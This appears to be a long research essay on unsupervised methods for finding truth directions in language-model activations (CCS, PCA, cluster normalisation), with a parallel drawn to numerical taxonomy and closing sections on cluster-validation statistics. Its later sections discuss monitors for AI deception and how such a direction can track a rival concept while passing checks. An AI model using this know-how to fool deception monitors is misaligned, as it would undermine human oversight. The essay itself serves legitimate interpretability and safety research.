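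Farquhar and colleagues fixed the sign of each probe using only the texts on other topics, so that errors about companies could not reverse it. With almost half of the random seeds on Chinchilla, CCS gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but stayed accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate on both, although a plot of the activations clearly separated company texts from the rest.

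The result is harder to interpret because each text ended with a line such as 'Alice says "Choice 1"'. The prompt implies that Alice would give the wrong answer about a company, so a direction that tracked whether the last line was true would also follow Alice's answers. The experiment shows that CCS can fail to give the correct topic, but the failure could come from ambiguity about which statement is supposed to be true.

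Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate on company texts, and none consistently gave Alice's answer. The modified prompt reduced the accuracy of the model's own output on companies from 96% to 39%. The unsupervised probes thus recovered the correct topic when the output often did not, as Burns and colleagues had hoped. Laurito and colleagues suspect that Alice's implied opinion was less salient because the model was smaller.

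### A change of wording

Using a plain prompt without any characters may not avoid the problem, because different plain prompts can give different results. Farquhar and colleagues tried three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default prompt asked whether an answer was true or false. A second introduced a professor with instructions to read questions literally and avoid popular myths, and a third kept the instructions but left out the professor. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods, especially PCA and k-means, were less accurate with the default prompt. The differences were less systematic on the other models.

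Laurito and colleagues considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, and their results on the dataset were too variable to interpret. They got clearer results with Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements.

| Method | Default | Literal instructions | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| First principal component | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |

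The labelled probe did equally well with every prompt, so a linear probe could read the answer from the activations in all three cases. The prompt affected the answer's salience (how easily a search without labels found it) but not its decodability (how well it could be predicted). This is a problem for anyone who has no labels, because only accuracy shows which prompt works best here, and measuring accuracy requires labels.

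Farquhar and colleagues also compared the answers of CCS and PCA item by item. If two methods are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. In every case they tested, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this calculation predicts. This weakly supports the view that both methods respond to the same salient structure despite their different objectives. The support is weak because any two methods will agree more than independence predicts if some questions are harder than others.

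### Are there only a few truth-like features?

Burns had already accepted in 2022 that a model might represent several features that behave like truth, such as what is true and what people would say is true, but expected there to be few of them. A model would rarely need to work out what one particular person thinks about a question unless the prompt mentioned that person. Burns thought a researcher could find one such feature, search for another uncorrelated with it, and continue until they had found them all.

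Choosing from a short list would then take very little information. Burns suggested using questions that no human can answer. On these, a feature for human opinion should give a probability close to 50%, while a feature for the model's own belief should give one close to 0% or 100% if the model encodes the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Predicting internet text requires some information about what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, so representing many points of view would help a model. Their companion post adds that a very capable model could also simulate agents that know more than any human. Such agents would be confident on the hard questions too, so Burns's test would not rule them out. A model might also represent an agent that is almost identical to itself but wrong about the one point being investigated. The list could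 also omit the model's own knowledge, if that knowledge appears only under certain prompts.

Neither side has much direct evidence. Farquhar and colleagues say their reasons are conceptual. They tried to find a case where CCS followed the beliefs of a political group, using statements that linked a political stance with mistaken beliefs, but got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They still thought their hypothesis was probably right, and listed a weak model, a bug and poor generalisation among the possible reasons for the failure.

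The disagreement matters most for future models, but even now, listing candidates works only if the researcher can tell which one is right. Farquhar and colleagues say that an objective way to tell would substantially change their minds about consistency-based methods, as would evidence that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of the agents it simulates.

### Removing the rival before the search

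If a salient rival concept misleads the search, one remedy is to remove it first. Laurito and colleagues do this with cluster normalisation. They average the two activations in each contrast pair and cluster the averages. Within each cluster, they subtract the means of the "Yes" and "No" halves separately and divide by the standard deviation. The original method subtracts the means across the whole dataset.

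The table of features above shows why this can work. Only the added word remains in the average of the two halves, so the pairs fall into a "Banana" group and a "Shed" group. Inside the "Banana" group, r is always +1, so the combination of word and label is the same for every pair, and subtracting the means removes it. The correctness of the label still varies within the group, so it remains.

The method improved accuracy on Mistral-7B with the modified prompts:

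| Experiment | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | First principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | First principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

These large gains for random words support the salience explanation, because removing the competing property made the right answer easier to find. Results were similar on most of the other models, but cluster normalisation made the Phi-2 probes worse when Alice's opinion was present. Cluster normalisation made almost no difference in the experiment with three prompts, which had no added property to remove.

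As Laurito and colleagues point out, the method depends on the averages containing no information about the right answer. This isn't guaranteed, because both halves of a pair contain the whole film review, so their average could encode its sentiment. If the algorithm grouped the pairs by sentiment, subtracting the means would remove the sentiment information the researcher was looking for.

When a rival is correlated with the truth, subtracting each group's mean also removes part of the truth signal. Suppose half of the reviews are positive and Alice is right about 90% of them, whether positive or negative. Among the reviews she calls positive, s is +1 for 90% and −1 for 10%, so its mean is 0.8. Subtracting this mean lowers the mean square of s within the group from 1 to 0.36. If Alice were always right, it would fall to zero. Laurito and colleagues assigned the words and opinions at random,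 so their experiments did not test this.

### Checking that the score reverses under negation

Another response is to require more consistency. CCS compares a statement followed by "Yes" with the same statement followed by "No". Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, add a second statement with the opposite meaning. Each pair consists of a harmful claim about a social group and a safe counterpart, which in some datasets is a direct negation. To evaluate probes rather than find better ones, they train an ordinary CCS probe and check whether its four outputs are consistent with each other.

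Write a⁺ and a⁻ for the outputs when "Yes" and "No" follow the safe statement, and b⁺ and b⁻ for the outputs when they follow the harmful one. The contradiction index is

a⁺b⁺ + a⁻b⁻,

which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The other measure, polar consistency, has the size

½[(a⁺ − b⁻)² + (a⁻ − b⁺)²].

It is close to zero when accepting one statement goes with rejecting the other. It is negative when the probe favours the safe statement with one ending and the harmful statement with the other ending.

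These checks rule out some properties that CCS allows. A probe for "mentions the Moon" gives the same answer to "The Moon is smaller than the Earth" and "The Moon is not smaller than the Earth", so its contradiction index is 1. But the proof for CCS extends to the new measures. For any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each pair of statements, setting a⁺ = b⁻ = h and a⁻ = b⁺ = 1 − h makes both measures zero. A probe that tracked the opinions of a consistent character would also pass.

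In an example from Sadiekh and colleagues, a probe that strongly favours the safe statements has a contradiction index of 0.17, and one that strongly favours the harmful statements has 0.20. The measures show that a probe treats the two statements as opposites, but not which one it favours or why.

Sadiekh and colleagues tested the probe on 16 models. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, it separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% of layers in smaller models. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless token "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, while switching from direct negations to a mixed set that included rephrased opposites changed it by only 0.07.

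Sadiekh and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores reflect knowledge encoded in the model. The control makes it unlikely that the probe was responding only to an extra word in the sentence. However, adding "not" also reverses a statement's social acceptability and its agreement with a particular set of political views, so the control can't separate these from a judgement that the statement is true.

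### Rivals in more realistic data

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on datasets closer to those a researcher might use. Besides CCS and PCA, they included methods that prompt the model for an answer, probes fitted on labels from an easier task, and ensembles of many directions.

One dataset paired a correct and an incorrect solution to the same school mathematics problem, and the task was to choose the better one. The researchers added a cue to one solution at random. In the sycophancy version, the prompt included a statement that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. In the other versions, that solution had extra punctuation or used a different tense from the other one. The model was Llama 3.1 8B.

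| Added cue | Fall in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| Professor's answer | more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | at most 5 points |
| Change of tense | at most 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer caused the largest fall because it was the most salient cue. This is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately, so their main evidence for ranking the cues by salience is the size of the fall. Measuring how much of the variance in the pair differences each cue explained would test this more directly.

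Cluster normalisation had worked well when the cue was "Banana" or "Shed", but they found no appreciable improvement when they tried it with CCS and PCA on the sycophancy version, where the cue is more natural. The professor gives a different number for each problem, so the averaged activations may not have formed neat groups as they did with two fixed words.

The LIAR dataset contains public statements labelled for both correctness and political leaning, so it already includes a rival concept. The two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about politics, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the correctness labels. When the prompt asked about facts, this was still true of every method except the ensembles of PCA directions. One possible explanation is that political leaning is more salient to the model. Another is that wording often reveals a statement's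 politics, whereas judging its accuracy takes specific knowledge that an 8-billion-parameter model may not have.

The same problem affects methods that use more than negation. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, introduced an algorithm that looks for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It was competitive with training on human labels for common misconceptions and mathematics. Canavan and colleagues used a method of similar accuracy that needs less computation and repeatedly gives the model its own earlier answers as examples. On LIAR, it too followed political leaning when the prompt asked about facts. It did better on a set of online comments when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. There it matched the explicitness labels better than the toxicity labels, while every other method without task labels matched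 the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

A last test used claims that have no agreed truth value. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with normative political claims, such as claims about how the law should treat a right. A good truth score would be high for correct solutions, low for incorrect ones and somewhere in between for the political claims. They measured this with the share of the total variance that came from variation among the mathematics scores,

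½Var(M) / [½Var(M) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_M − μ_P)²],

where M stands for the mathematics scores, P for the political scores, and μ for the average of each. The share is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and close to 100% if the political scores all lie near the mathematics average.

On Llama 3.1 70B, some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but the share was below 60% for every method that worked without labels for the task. If the two averages are equal, a share of 60% means that the political scores have two-thirds of the variance of the mathematics scores. CCS had a different problem, because its scores largely separated the mathematics from the politics. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing such different kinds of text is unrealistic and encouraged this result. But someone using the direction without labels would see only confident scores, and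 could easily mistake a split by subject for a split between true and false.

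## What numerical taxonomy learned about validating groups

Peter Sneath, a British medical researcher, faced a similar problem with bacteria in the 1950s. While preparing a thesis on infections by *Chromobacterium*, he sorted 38 strains into two broad groups and wondered whether the groups were different species. Taxonomists, the biologists who classify organisms, had no agreed way to decide. According to *Well-Structured Biology* (Sterner, 2014), Sneath found that bacterial taxonomists emphasised some traits over others for no clear reason and made claims about evolution that they could not justify.

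Robert Sokal came to numerical taxonomy at the University of Kansas through a lunchtime bet that mathematics could classify organisms better than traditional methods. The entomologist Charles Michener supplied data on 122 characters (traits that can differ between organisms) in 98 species of bee. Sokal's calculations slightly improved on the classification Michener had made by eye. They took a couple of years to realise that the method had measured only how much the bees resembled each other, not their evolutionary history.

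In *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963) and a revised version published in 1973, Sokal and Sneath proposed classifying organisms by overall similarity, calculated from many characters without assumptions about evolution. Biologists call this approach phenetics. A 1993 email to an academic discussion list (*Darwin-L Message Log 3:73*) quotes the 1973 book on judging relationships "purely on the basis of resemblances existing now in the material at hand".

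### From characters to a tree

The taxonomist chooses organisms and characters, then codes each character as a number. Sokal and Sneath accepted any character that did not logically repeat another. Suppose someone classifies a lizard, a crocodile and a bird by five characters, writing 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent".

| Character | Lizard | Crocodile | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart with four chambers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
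| Feathers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wings | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Toothless beak | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Steady, warm body temperature | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next step is to calculate the similarity of every pair. A simple measure is the share of characters on which two organisms match. The lizard and the crocodile match on four of the five, the crocodile and the bird on one, and the lizard and the bird on none. Counting mismatches instead gives distances of 1, 4 and 5.

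A clustering algorithm joins the closest pair, treats it as a single group, and repeats until everything is in one group. In average linkage, a common version, the distance between two groups is the average distance between their members. The lizard and the crocodile join at a distance of 1, and the bird joins them at ½(4 + 5) = 4.5. These joins form a tree in which the height of each join is its distance. Cutting the tree at a height of 3 puts the lizard and the crocodile in one group and the bird in another.

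Sokal and Sneath gave every character equal weight because they thought of characters as a sample of the genome. Sterner sets out the assumptions behind this. The nexus hypothesis is that most genes affect several characters and each character is affected by several genes. The nonspecificity hypothesis is that no large class of genes affects only one kind of character or one region of the body. If both are right, there is no reason to weight any character more than another, and almost any large sample of characters should give an unbiased estimate of how similar two genomes are.

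Sokal and Sneath also expected the estimate to become more stable as the number of characters grew. If two organisms match on a share p of all possible characters, and the taxonomist samples n of them at random, the standard error of the estimate is

√[p(1 − p)/n].

With p = 0.8, the standard error is 0.04 for 100 characters and 0.02 for 400. But the formula covers only random error. Measuring 400 skull features could give a very stable estimate of how similar two animals' skulls are but a poor estimate of how similar the animals are overall.

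### How well a tree fits the similarities

A tree simplifies the distances used to build it. In the example, the bird is at a distance of 4 from the crocodile and 5 from the lizard, but the tree shows 4.5 for both. In 1962 Sokal and F. James Rohlf proposed a measure of this distortion, the cophenetic correlation. The cophenetic distance between two organisms is the height at which the tree first puts them in the same group. The measure is the Pearson correlation between the original distances and the cophenetic ones, according to PRIMER-e's *Cophenetic correlation*, a manual page for statistical software.

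| Pair | Original distance | Cophenetic distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard and crocodile | 1 | 1 |
| Crocodile and bird | 4 | 4.5 |
| Lizard and bird | 5 | 4.5 |

Both columns have an average of 3.33. The squared deviations from this average add up to 8.67 in the first column and 8.17 in the second, and the products of the deviations add up to 8.17. The correlation is therefore

8.17 / √(8.67 × 8.17) = 0.97.

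According to the documentation for the statistical language R, a high correlation is a reason to accept the tree as a summary of the data, but otherwise the tree only describes the algorithm's output.

Even a high correlation is hard to interpret without a baseline. With three organisms and average linkage, the correlation is at least 0.5 unless all the distances are equal, because the algorithm calculates the heights from the same distances. Statisticians later developed indices that compare a clustering with what chance would produce.

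The example also shows that a tree can fit well and still be wrong about ancestry. Crocodiles share a more recent ancestor with birds than with lizards, so a tree of descent would join the crocodile and the bird first. That tree has a cophenetic correlation of −0.28 with the same distances, whatever the heights of its two joins. The tree with the wrong ancestry scores far better because the measure compares a tree only with the distances.

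### Do larvae and adults give the same groups?

Taxonomists also looked for congruence, where separate sets of characters give the same groups. If the nonspecificity hypothesis is right, different sets sample the same genome and should roughly agree. Insects are a demanding test because a larva and an adult have the same genome but may live quite differently. *Congruence of Larval and Adult Classifications in Aedes* (Rohlf, 1963) compares the two stages in a genus of mosquitoes. Michener later compared four sets of characters from a group of bees.

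Young allodapine bees grow up together in a shared burrow, whereas the larvae of most bees live in separate cells. *Discordant Evolution and the Classification of Allodapine Bees* (Michener, 1977) reports that allodapine larvae vary more in form than all other bee larvae combined, with different structures for holding their position in the burrow and handling food. Most of the adults look much alike. But in species that live as parasites in their relatives' nests, the larvae closely resemble those of their non-parasitic relatives, while the adults have diverged sharply.

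Michener placed 269 variables on the bees' evolutionary tree, in four sets covering larvae, pupae, the outside of the adult and the male genitals. The environment had affected each set differently, and Michener concluded that classifying the bees by similarity would give "exceedingly different" results from one set to another. New kinds of data, such as biochemical characters, could change the classification again.

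This is strong evidence against the nonspecificity hypothesis for these bees. A classification from even hundreds of larval characters might be very stable and summarise the larvae accurately, but it would not be a classification of the bees by overall similarity.

When two sets of traits produce different groups, the disagreement does not show which grouping, if either, is right. Willi Hennig, the German entomologist who founded cladistics, thought that many conflicts between larval and adult classifications arose because taxonomists had compared only degrees of similarity, without asking whether a shared trait came from a distant ancestor or a recent one.

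Congruence between two sets of characters can also mislead. If two unrelated species spend their whole lives in fast-flowing water, their larvae might evolve similar shapes, and so might their adults. The larval and adult characters would then agree on a group that reflects habitat rather than descent. Congruence is better evidence when the sets of characters have been exposed to different influences.

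### The dispute over ancestry

Ernst Mayr, a leading evolutionary biologist, had been trying to reform classification since the 1940s. Sterner and Lidgard (2014) describe both Mayr and the numerical taxonomists as wanting to formalise it. But Mayr wanted classifications to help biologists study evolution and the origin of species, and he objected to giving all traits equal weight. A trait that has rarely changed may provide better evidence of descent than a dozen traits that change with diet. Appearance can also be a poor guide to species, since a male and a female of one species may look less alike than two females of different species.

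The cladists were stricter. They required each group to consist of an ancestor and all its descendants, and they accepted only shared innovations as evidence. The lizard and the crocodile match on four of the five characters in the table, but only because both lack features that birds have. The common ancestor of all three also lacked those features, so the matches are not evidence of which two animals are most closely related. The only shared innovation is the four-chambered heart, which links the crocodile with the bird. But a single innovation can mislead. Mammals, for example, evolved four-chambered hearts separately. Cladists therefore look for the tree that best accounts for many characters.

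Sokal and Sneath thought that reasoning from ancestry was circular. Biologists usually have to infer ancestry from resemblances, especially where fossils are scarce, so they cannot start by using ancestry to decide which resemblances count. Hennig accepted that the reasoning looked logically circular, but did not think this made it a bad research method. A biologist can propose a tree from some evidence, check it against other evidence such as geographical distribution, correct it, and check again.

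The pheneticists also had a different view of what a classification is for, following the botanist John Gilmour. He called a classification natural if it took account of all its members' attributes and so served many purposes, and artificial if it used few attributes and served a narrow purpose. Sokal and Sneath judged how natural a classification was by how many general statements it supported about its groups. For example, knowing only that an animal is a bird lets someone predict that it has feathers, a beak and a four-chambered heart, while knowing only that it weighs more than a cat lets them predict much less. On this view, a classification deserves acceptance for how much it summarises and predicts, which it can do without matching ancestry.

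Cladists could accept prediction as a test and still expect their classifications to outperform rival ones. Kavanaugh, in *Hennigian Phylogenetics in Contemporary Systematics*, includes predictive power among the standards for comparing classifications, covering both the unobserved traits of known organisms and the existence of undiscovered organisms. Part of the dispute is therefore testable, because a biologist can build a classification from some characters and see how well it predicts others.

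By the early 1980s, several researchers had reported that classifications based on descent did better on such standards, and others had criticised their data and methods. Michener took a position between the two camps. He thought a hypothesis about descent should be more stable than a similarity classification when new characters were added, but that a classification based on descent alone would sometimes group very different bees or separate very similar ones.

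Cladistics largely replaced phenetics in the study of evolutionary relationships. Numerical taxonomy did best in microbiology, where Sneath had started. Sterner reports that botanists received it moderately well and zoologists adopted it only occasionally.

### Invented animals with a known family tree

Nobody had watched the real groups in these studies evolve, so each side could compare its results only with an estimate of the true tree. Joseph Camin, a biologist at the University of Kansas, avoided this problem by inventing a group of animals. He drew one animal, traced it with small changes to make its descendants, and continued through 19 periods of evolution. The 29 living species and 48 fossil species he produced are known as Caminalcules.

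Sokal (1983) published the full family tree for the first time in *A Phylogenetic Analysis of the Caminalcules. I. The Data Base*. Camin had given Sokal the tree in 1970, but Sokal restricted access to it, even among colleagues on the project, and became closely familiar with it only during the final analyses in 1981. Two other researchers had first coded the characters in the 1960s, before Sokal had the tree. But Sokal re-examined every character for the 1983 study while mapping it onto the known tree, so the revised coding was not done blind.

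Sokal coded the living species on 85 characters, standardised the characters, and clustered the species by average linkage. The resulting tree had a cophenetic correlation of 0.965, the highest of any similarity classification of these animals up to then. Its five main clusters, which Sokal called genera, all corresponded to branches of the true tree, so clustering by similarity had recovered real lines of descent. But those branches began at very different times, even though the five genera appeared as groups of equal rank in the similarity tree.

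The cophenetic correlation did not predict how well the method would recover the rest of the history. In a companion paper, Sokal found that numerical methods reconstructed the true tree only moderately well. Similarity clustering did worse than several parsimony methods, which search for the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes.

The choice of similarity measure also affected the groups. Sokal's main analysis used the correlation between two animals' characters, which depends more on shape than on size. For example, an animal with measurements of 1, 2 and 3 has a correlation of 1 with an animal whose measurements are 2, 4 and 6, although the distance between them is not zero. Rohlf and Sokal had already shown that correlations and distances gave substantially different trees. Sokal preferred correlations partly because they produced groups closer to those that taxonomists formed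 by looking at the drawings. Human judgement therefore helped to select the method, even though the calculation did not use it.

Small errors in the data mattered less. Sokal checked the original coding and found that 13 of its 2,494 entries seemed to be wrong. Remeasuring and recoding changed 33 of the 85 characters in some way. The new trees arranged individual species differently, but the genera stayed the same.

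How far these results apply to real organisms depends on how realistic the drawings are. The Caminalcules come from a single invented history, and Camin never wrote down the rules he used to change them. Sokal compared them with 19 datasets from the literature on numerical taxonomy and found that they fell within the normal range on measures such as homoplasy (the amount of evolution that repeats or reverses an earlier change). This makes it less likely that the animals were unusually easy or hard to classify, but Camin may still have had some artistic habit that those measures missed.

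### Applying the lessons to directions

Sokal and Sneath considered numerical taxonomy one of many methods "equally applicable to concepts and entities other than organisms". In a language model, texts replace organisms, and the entries of an activation vector replace characters (an organism's traits). The taxonomists' checks therefore have rough counterparts for language models, but a direction that tracks the wrong concept could pass any of them.

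| Check in taxonomy | Counterpart for a direction | How a wrong direction could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cophenetic correlation | A low loss, or a large share of the variance | A rival concept is more salient |
| Congruence of larval and adult characters | The same direction from different topics or prompts | The same rival is present in all of them |
| Prediction of unmeasured characters | Correct scores on new statements | The rival is still correlated with the concept |
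| Recovery of a known family tree | Recovery of behaviour that researchers planted in a model | The planted behaviour is unusually easy to find |

In the earlier example with two axes, the first principal component followed the character's opinion instead of the truth, much as the tree here joined the crocodile to the lizard instead of the bird. In both cases, the measure of fit accurately describes the data but is not evidence for the further claim a researcher might want to make.

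Congruence, the agreement between results from different sets of data, is more informative, provided the researcher chooses the sets carefully. Neighbouring layers are a poor choice because each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so a rival concept in one is likely to appear in the next. Prompts on different subjects, such as astronomy and cookery, are more like the larval and adult traits that taxonomists compared. But if every prompt contains a character whose opinions are mostly right, searches on both subjects could agree on a direction that tracks the character's opinion instead of the intended concept. A better pair of datasets would have a character who is mostly right in one and a character who is mostly wrong in the other.

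Treating all the numbers alike does not make a search neutral. Taxonomists who weighted characters equally still got different classifications depending on which characters they measured and how they calculated similarity. Principal component analysis gives more influence to activation entries that vary more, unless they are first standardised to have equal variance. Without labels, the data can't show which approach is right for finding truth. A researcher who tries both and keeps the direction that looks more like truth has used human judgement, much as Sokal did in preferring correlations.

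The taxonomists' experience also suggests that improvements may come more from better data than from better algorithms. Sterner cites an estimate by the botanist Brent Mishler that taxonomists spend 95% of their time gathering and analysing characters and less than 5% turning them into a tree, although most theoretical work has concerned the second step. Results from contrast pairs suggest the same, since principal component analysis did almost as well as CCS on the same pairs, while rewording the prompt could greatly affect both.

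The comparison fails because taxonomy and neural network research try to recover different kinds of things. Organisms have one true ancestry, apart from complications such as bacteria that exchange genes. Biologists may never learn it, but it doesn't depend on how they define their terms, so two different family trees for the same organisms cannot both be right. Simple factual truth is fairly similar, since the Moon is smaller than the Earth regardless of why someone asks.

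Deception may have no single correct boundary. A model might choose a true answer because the user will misunderstand it, tell a lie as a character in a story, or repeat a falsehood it was trained to state. One researcher might count only the first as deception, and another the first and the third. Both could have good reasons, and there is no hidden record like Camin's tree to prove either of them wrong. A researcher has to decide how to classify such cases before asking whether a direction tracks deception.

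A monitor for deception has a narrow purpose, so it needs what Gilmour called an artificial classification. The pheneticists Sokal and Sneath wanted a general classification that would serve all scientists. Their standard of usefulness therefore doesn't suit the monitor, though it may seem a better fit than the cladists' standard of descent. A direction that separates mathematics from politics may predict far more about a text than one that separates honest from deceptive answers, and still be useless for the monitor.

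## Testing for structure beyond chance

K-means and principal component analysis return a result even when the activations are pure noise. A researcher therefore needs to check whether a direction separates the texts more clearly than it would by chance. The baseline might be random numbers, random labels or a network with random weights, and each tests a different claim.

### The silhouette

The silhouette, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987, measures how much closer a point is to its own group than to the nearest other group. For point i, let a(i) be the average distance to the other points in its group, and b(i) the average distance to the points in the nearest other group. Then

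s(i) = [b(i) − a(i)] / max{a(i), b(i)}.

The value is near 1 for a point deep inside a well-separated group, 0 for a point equally close to both groups, and negative for a point closer to the other group. The average over all points scores the whole clustering.

The distance between two texts along a direction is the difference between their scores. Suppose six texts score 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, and a threshold of 5 divides them into two groups. The text that scores 2 is at distances of 1 and 2 from the others in its group, which average a = 1.5, and at distances of 6, 7 and 8 from the texts in the other group, which average b = 7. Its silhouette is (7 − 1.5)/7 = 0.79, and the average for all six texts is 0.83.

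Scores along a single direction can have an average silhouette above 0.5, which a common rule of thumb treats as a sign of reasonable structure, even when they have no natural groups. For example, the scores 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 are evenly spaced, but splitting them at 5 gives an average silhouette of 0.51.

### The gap statistic

The gap statistic deals with this by including a comparison with data that has no groups. Robert Tibshirani, Guenther Walther and Trevor Hastie proposed it in 2001. Let W(k) be the sum of the squared distances between the points and their cluster centres when there are k clusters. The researcher generates B reference datasets, usually with points spread evenly over the same range as the real ones, clusters each in the same way, and calculates

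Gap(k) = (1/B) Σ log W*(k) − log W(k),

where W*(k) is the value for a reference dataset and the sum runs over all B of them. The usual rule accepts the smallest k for which Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k + 1) − s(k + 1), where s(k + 1) allows for random variation among the reference datasets. This rule can return a single group, whereas the silhouette is defined only for two or more.

Cutting a large set of evenly spread scores in half reduces W to a quarter of its value, so log W falls by log 4, or 1.39. Two real groups should produce a larger fall. The table gives large-sample values for three sets of scores, each cut in the middle.

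| Scores on the direction | Average silhouette | Fall in log W | Gap(2) − Gap(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 10 | 0.63 | 1.39 | 0 |
| One bell curve | 0.55 | 1.01 | −0.37 |
| Two blocks, from 0 to 2 and from 8 to 10 | 0.92 | 3.89 | 2.51 |

The silhouette is above 0.5 in every row, but the gap statistic finds two groups only in the last.

### Repeating the search on reference data

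Generating random scores is not enough if the researcher searched for the direction, because a search can find separation in noise. Suppose there are 300 texts, each with an activation of 4,096 numbers. Because there are more dimensions than texts, there is almost always a direction that gives any chosen half of the texts a score of exactly 1 and the other half exactly −1. The average silhouette along that direction is 1, even if the activations are random.

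A fair comparison requires running the whole search on sets of random activations before calculating the silhouette or the gap for each. The random activations should also match the real ones in every property except the one being tested. For example, points drawn from a multivariate normal distribution with the same variances and correlations as the real activations stretch in the same directions but form no separate groups. If the real activations give a higher silhouette than nearly all of the random sets, they contain separate groups as well as being stretched along an axis.

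That would show that the groups are separate, but not what they mean. In the earlier example with two axes, truth (±1) and the character's opinion (±2) each take only two values, so the silhouette is 1 along either axis. In the plane, the silhouette is 0.76 when the points are grouped by opinion and 0.38 when grouped by truth, so someone who chose the grouping with the higher value would choose the character's opinion.

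### Different indices give different answers

The silhouette is one of many indices for internal validation. Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025), in *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited*, compared 26 of them on 16,177 artificial datasets with known groups. They produced candidate clusterings with eight algorithms and measured how well each index's ranking of the candidates matched a ranking based on the known groups. The silhouette had the highest average rank correlation, 0.69. The Dunn index, another classic measure, averaged only 0.10, and one recent index averaged slightly below zero.

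The ranking of the indices also depended on the algorithm and the data. The silhouette came first for k-means but seventh for single linkage, an algorithm that joins groups by their closest members. Every index did worse when the groups overlapped, and the silhouette's average correlation fell to 0.53. Overlap matters for a truth direction because the scores of true and false statements often overlap.

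Benchmarks can also disagree. *From A-to-Z Review of Clustering Validation Indices* (Hassan, Tayfor and colleagues, 2024) counted how often each index found the right number of clusters in 14 trials with a single algorithm. The CS index succeeded in 13 trials and the silhouette in 8. In the much larger benchmark by Simpson and colleagues, the CS index had an average correlation of only 0.36, far below the silhouette's. A researcher who tries several indices and reports the most favourable one can therefore make weak structure look strong. Choosing the index before seeing the results prevents this.

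### Control tasks

Training a probe on random labels tests whether its accuracy reflects the activations or the probe's own ability to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't predict these random tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word.

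They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorise nearly any set of tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

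Critics have questioned whether the control task is a fair match for the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, while the control task always gives it the same tag. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task but not for the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74% on a similar control task, even though other tests suggested that the method could learn little by itself. The paper suggests that activations may contain the information needed for the control task. If they encode which word is present, a probe can use that to look up the word's random tag.

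A later version of the control tests a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful information. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other. To check a truth direction that might be tracking topic, one could likewise shuffle the true and false labels within each topic and see how much of the AUROC remains.

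An unsupervised search never sees labels, so it cannot memorise random ones. But a researcher may use labels afterwards to choose a layer, a sign or a sparse autoencoder feature, and that choice can fit noise. Suppose an autoencoder has 65,536 features and the researcher looks for one that separates 10 true statements from 10 false ones. If none of the features has anything to do with truth and no scores are tied, each has a 2 in 184,756 chance of separating the statements perfectly in either direction, so on average about 0.7 features would do so by luck. Shuffling the labels and repeating the choice shows how well the best feature can separate the statements by chance.

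### Randomised networks

Data with no structure is an easy baseline to beat, because real text has structure before any model processes it. A harder test keeps the text and the architecture but removes what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this kind of comparison. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 places have nothing to do with emotion, about 50 will still pass a test at the 5% level.

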